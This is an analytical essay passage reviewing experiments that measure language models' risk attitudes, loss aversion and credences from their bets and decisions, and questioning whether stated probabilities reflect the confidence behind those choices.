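Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, estimated models' utility for money from contracts to write code. A model saw nine programming tasks in a row. For each, it stated how likely it was to succeed and accepted or declined the contract. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was then told whether it had earned or lost $1, along with its total so far. The researchers ran 512 sequences, arranged so that the model could solve half of the tasks. The dollars existed only in the conversation, but the model's code determined whether it won them.

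A model that valued every dollar equally would accept whenever its credence in success was above 0.5. For each total from −$8 to $8, Barkan and colleagues looked for the stated probability that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. They assumed that the model was indifferent at this threshold. If the threshold at a total of w dollars is t, then

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

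They set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 and calculated the other utilities step by step. Suppose a model's threshold is 0.75 at every total. At a total of $0 the equation becomes 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is −3. At a total of $1 it becomes 0.75 × u(2) = 1, so u(2) is about 1.33. Each dollar is then worth a third as much as the one before.

The thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions, and every model was risk averse at every total. But the calculation treats the stated probability as the model's credence, and the stated probabilities were too high, with every model predicting on average that it would succeed more than half the time. Suppose a model values every dollar equally but states 0.75 when its credence is 0.5. It will accept contracts only when it states a probability above 0.75, and the equation will assign it the steep utilities described above.

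Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities a model states may differ from the confidence that guides its decisions. They answer that the stated probabilities predict the decisions well. But they would also predict the decisions well if the model always overstated its confidence by the same amount.

The same doubt applies to how the models learned. After several failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts, while its stated chance of success fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues take this as a sign of high risk aversion. It could also mean that the model's credence fell more than its stated chance of success did.

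The thresholds may be higher for the same reasons that could explain why weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study needed more confidence to accept a bet, but the prompt itself may also have raised them. Along with the goal of maximizing profit, it included an instruction to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed" and a warning that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. A model that followed this advice would look risk averse whatever dollars were worth to it.

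A utility function for total profit also has strange implications if the thresholds are high. With a threshold of 0.75 at every total, each dollar would be worth a third as much as the one before. If the first dollar won from zero adds 1 to utility, all possible winnings together would add at most 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5, while losing one dollar would lower utility by 3. The model would have to turn down an even chance of losing $1 or winning a billion. As with Rabin's example, it is more plausible that the model gives losses extra weight, or that the stated probabilities are too high.

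### How much losses count

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, directly measured how heavily models weigh losses. They had nine models choose between sure sums and even-chance gambles, with the chances stated and gains and losses of 20 pence to £12. They then estimated how much a pound lost counted relative to a pound gained. The estimated ratios ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, whereas estimates for people are usually around 2.

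If a model is just willing to buy a ticket at half its payout, an observer who assumed that it weights losses and gains equally would infer a credence of 0.5. But if losses count λ times as much as gains, its credence is λ / (1 + λ). This is between 0.47 and 0.61 for the models' weights, and about 0.67 if losses count double. So loss aversion, which small stakes can't remove, seems to be a smaller problem for most of these models than for people. However, these estimates assume that the models treated the stated even chances as even, and no utility function described Llama 4 Maverick's choices well.

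Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how happy or unhappy each outcome would make them. When a model rated one outcome at a time, it usually rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but equal losses only about halfway to the bottom. This difference largely disappeared when the models made choices, and the ratings didn't reliably predict those choices better than the sums of money did. An observer who used the ratings as utilities would therefore get the wrong credences. Ramsey had similar doubts about measuring belief by the strength of a feeling.

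### Betting against a stated probability

Some experimenters tell the model which utility function to use. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probabilities of events on the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they gave each model $100 to bet at the market's odds, told it to maximize either linear or logarithmic utility, and said that no real money would change hands.

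Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens, its price is q, and the model's credence in the event is p. When p is above q, a chooser with logarithmic utility should bet a share of (p − q) / (1 − q) of its money, while a chooser with linear utility should bet all of it. For example, if the chooser has $100, the price is 0.454 and its credence is 0.554, it should bet $18.30 with logarithmic utility and the whole $100 with linear utility. Either chooser should bet on the event if its credence is above the price and against it if its credence is below.

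The models often bet against the side that their own stated probabilities favoured. None chose that side more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against it in a majority of cases. Most models' logarithmic bets were further from the best amounts than bets of zero would have been. Pal and colleagues had first tested the models on a fair coin with mispriced odds, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly, so difficulty with the arithmetic can't fully explain the failures.

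Risk aversion can't explain them either. A risk-averse chooser has a reason to bet less, but not to bet on the side where it expects to lose money. The market price might have changed the model's probability, as a stranger's generous odds might change a person's. But a model that moved from 0.6 part of the way towards a price of 0.454 would still be above the price, so it should still bet on the event. Random variation between conversations could reverse a bet when the stated probability is close to the price, but it shouldn't make a model choose the wrong side more than half the time.

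Each model mostly chose the same sides under both utility functions, so its bets weren't random. They may reflect a credence that the stated probabilities didn't capture. Pal and colleagues think this is partly true, but they also think the models may have no fixed confidence behind their decisions. All seven models are now old, and the newer ones Smolin and Wilder tested were much more consistent.

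*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a different mistake. Models that could decline to answer a question kept answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer was high and their stated confidence was low. If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns none, raising the penalty from 1 point to 9 should raise the confidence a model needs before answering from 0.5 to 0.9. If the penalty hardly affects whether a model answers, its choices reveal little about its credence.

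### When payoffs change the stated probability

All these estimates assume that introducing payoffs doesn't change the model's credence. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They took ten cases from each of 20 datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and education. They asked a model five times for the probability of an event, without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave it the same evidence with a choice and its costs, and asked for a probability and a decision.

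In one case, the model had to decide whether to offer academic support to a student who had failed every course. The penalty was 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then dropped out, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. The researchers used five pairs of penalties and described each choice in eight ways, including as an insurance policy, a bet and a trade, while keeping the evidence about the student the same.

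The stated probabilities changed anyway. Some change is inevitable because a model's answers vary randomly, so Yamin and colleagues measured this variation and removed it. For example, if the average change is 0.20 and this variation alone would produce 0.12, the remainder is √(0.20² − 0.12²) = 0.16. For the six models they tested, the remainder was between 0.10 and 0.27, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

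Ramsey warned that offering a bet might alter the opinion it was meant to measure, and the effect is large here. If a model's credence is 0.3 before it reads about the payoffs and 0.5 afterwards, even a perfect method of interpreting its bet will give 0.5. Some descriptions of the payoffs might provide evidence about the event, as the price of insurance can be evidence of the risk. But the averages don't show whether the probabilities rose or fell, so we can't tell whether the models gave an event a higher probability when missing it carried a large penalty. The measurements are also of stated probabilities, which could change while the credences stayed the same.

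The models often didn't act on the new probability either. When they answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions conflicted with the probability in the same answer. Barkan and colleagues found much better agreement between decisions and probabilities, partly because they let each model have its own threshold, whereas here the stated costs fixed the threshold. Without reasoning, the models also correctly identified which costs a prompt had left out, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases.

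Yamin and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the models, training them further on examples that paired each model's own original probability with the decision that followed from it. When trained to give short answers, the models made fewer wrong decisions, and their probabilities shifted by only 0.02 to 0.12 after allowing for random variation. The decisions improved about as much on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones, but less when the choice took an unfamiliar form, where 16% to 43% were still wrong. The probabilities, by contrast, were less stable on unfamiliar subjects than with unfamiliar wordings.

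Training of this kind makes a model more useful. But if the model has learned to repeat its first estimate and calculate a decision from it, agreement between the estimate and the decision no longer suggests that each came independently from the same credence.

The six models were small, with 2 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). When it reasoned before answering, the largest model already kept its probabilities about as stable as the trained version did. The strongest current models may therefore be less affected by payoffs, but Yamin and colleagues didn't test any.
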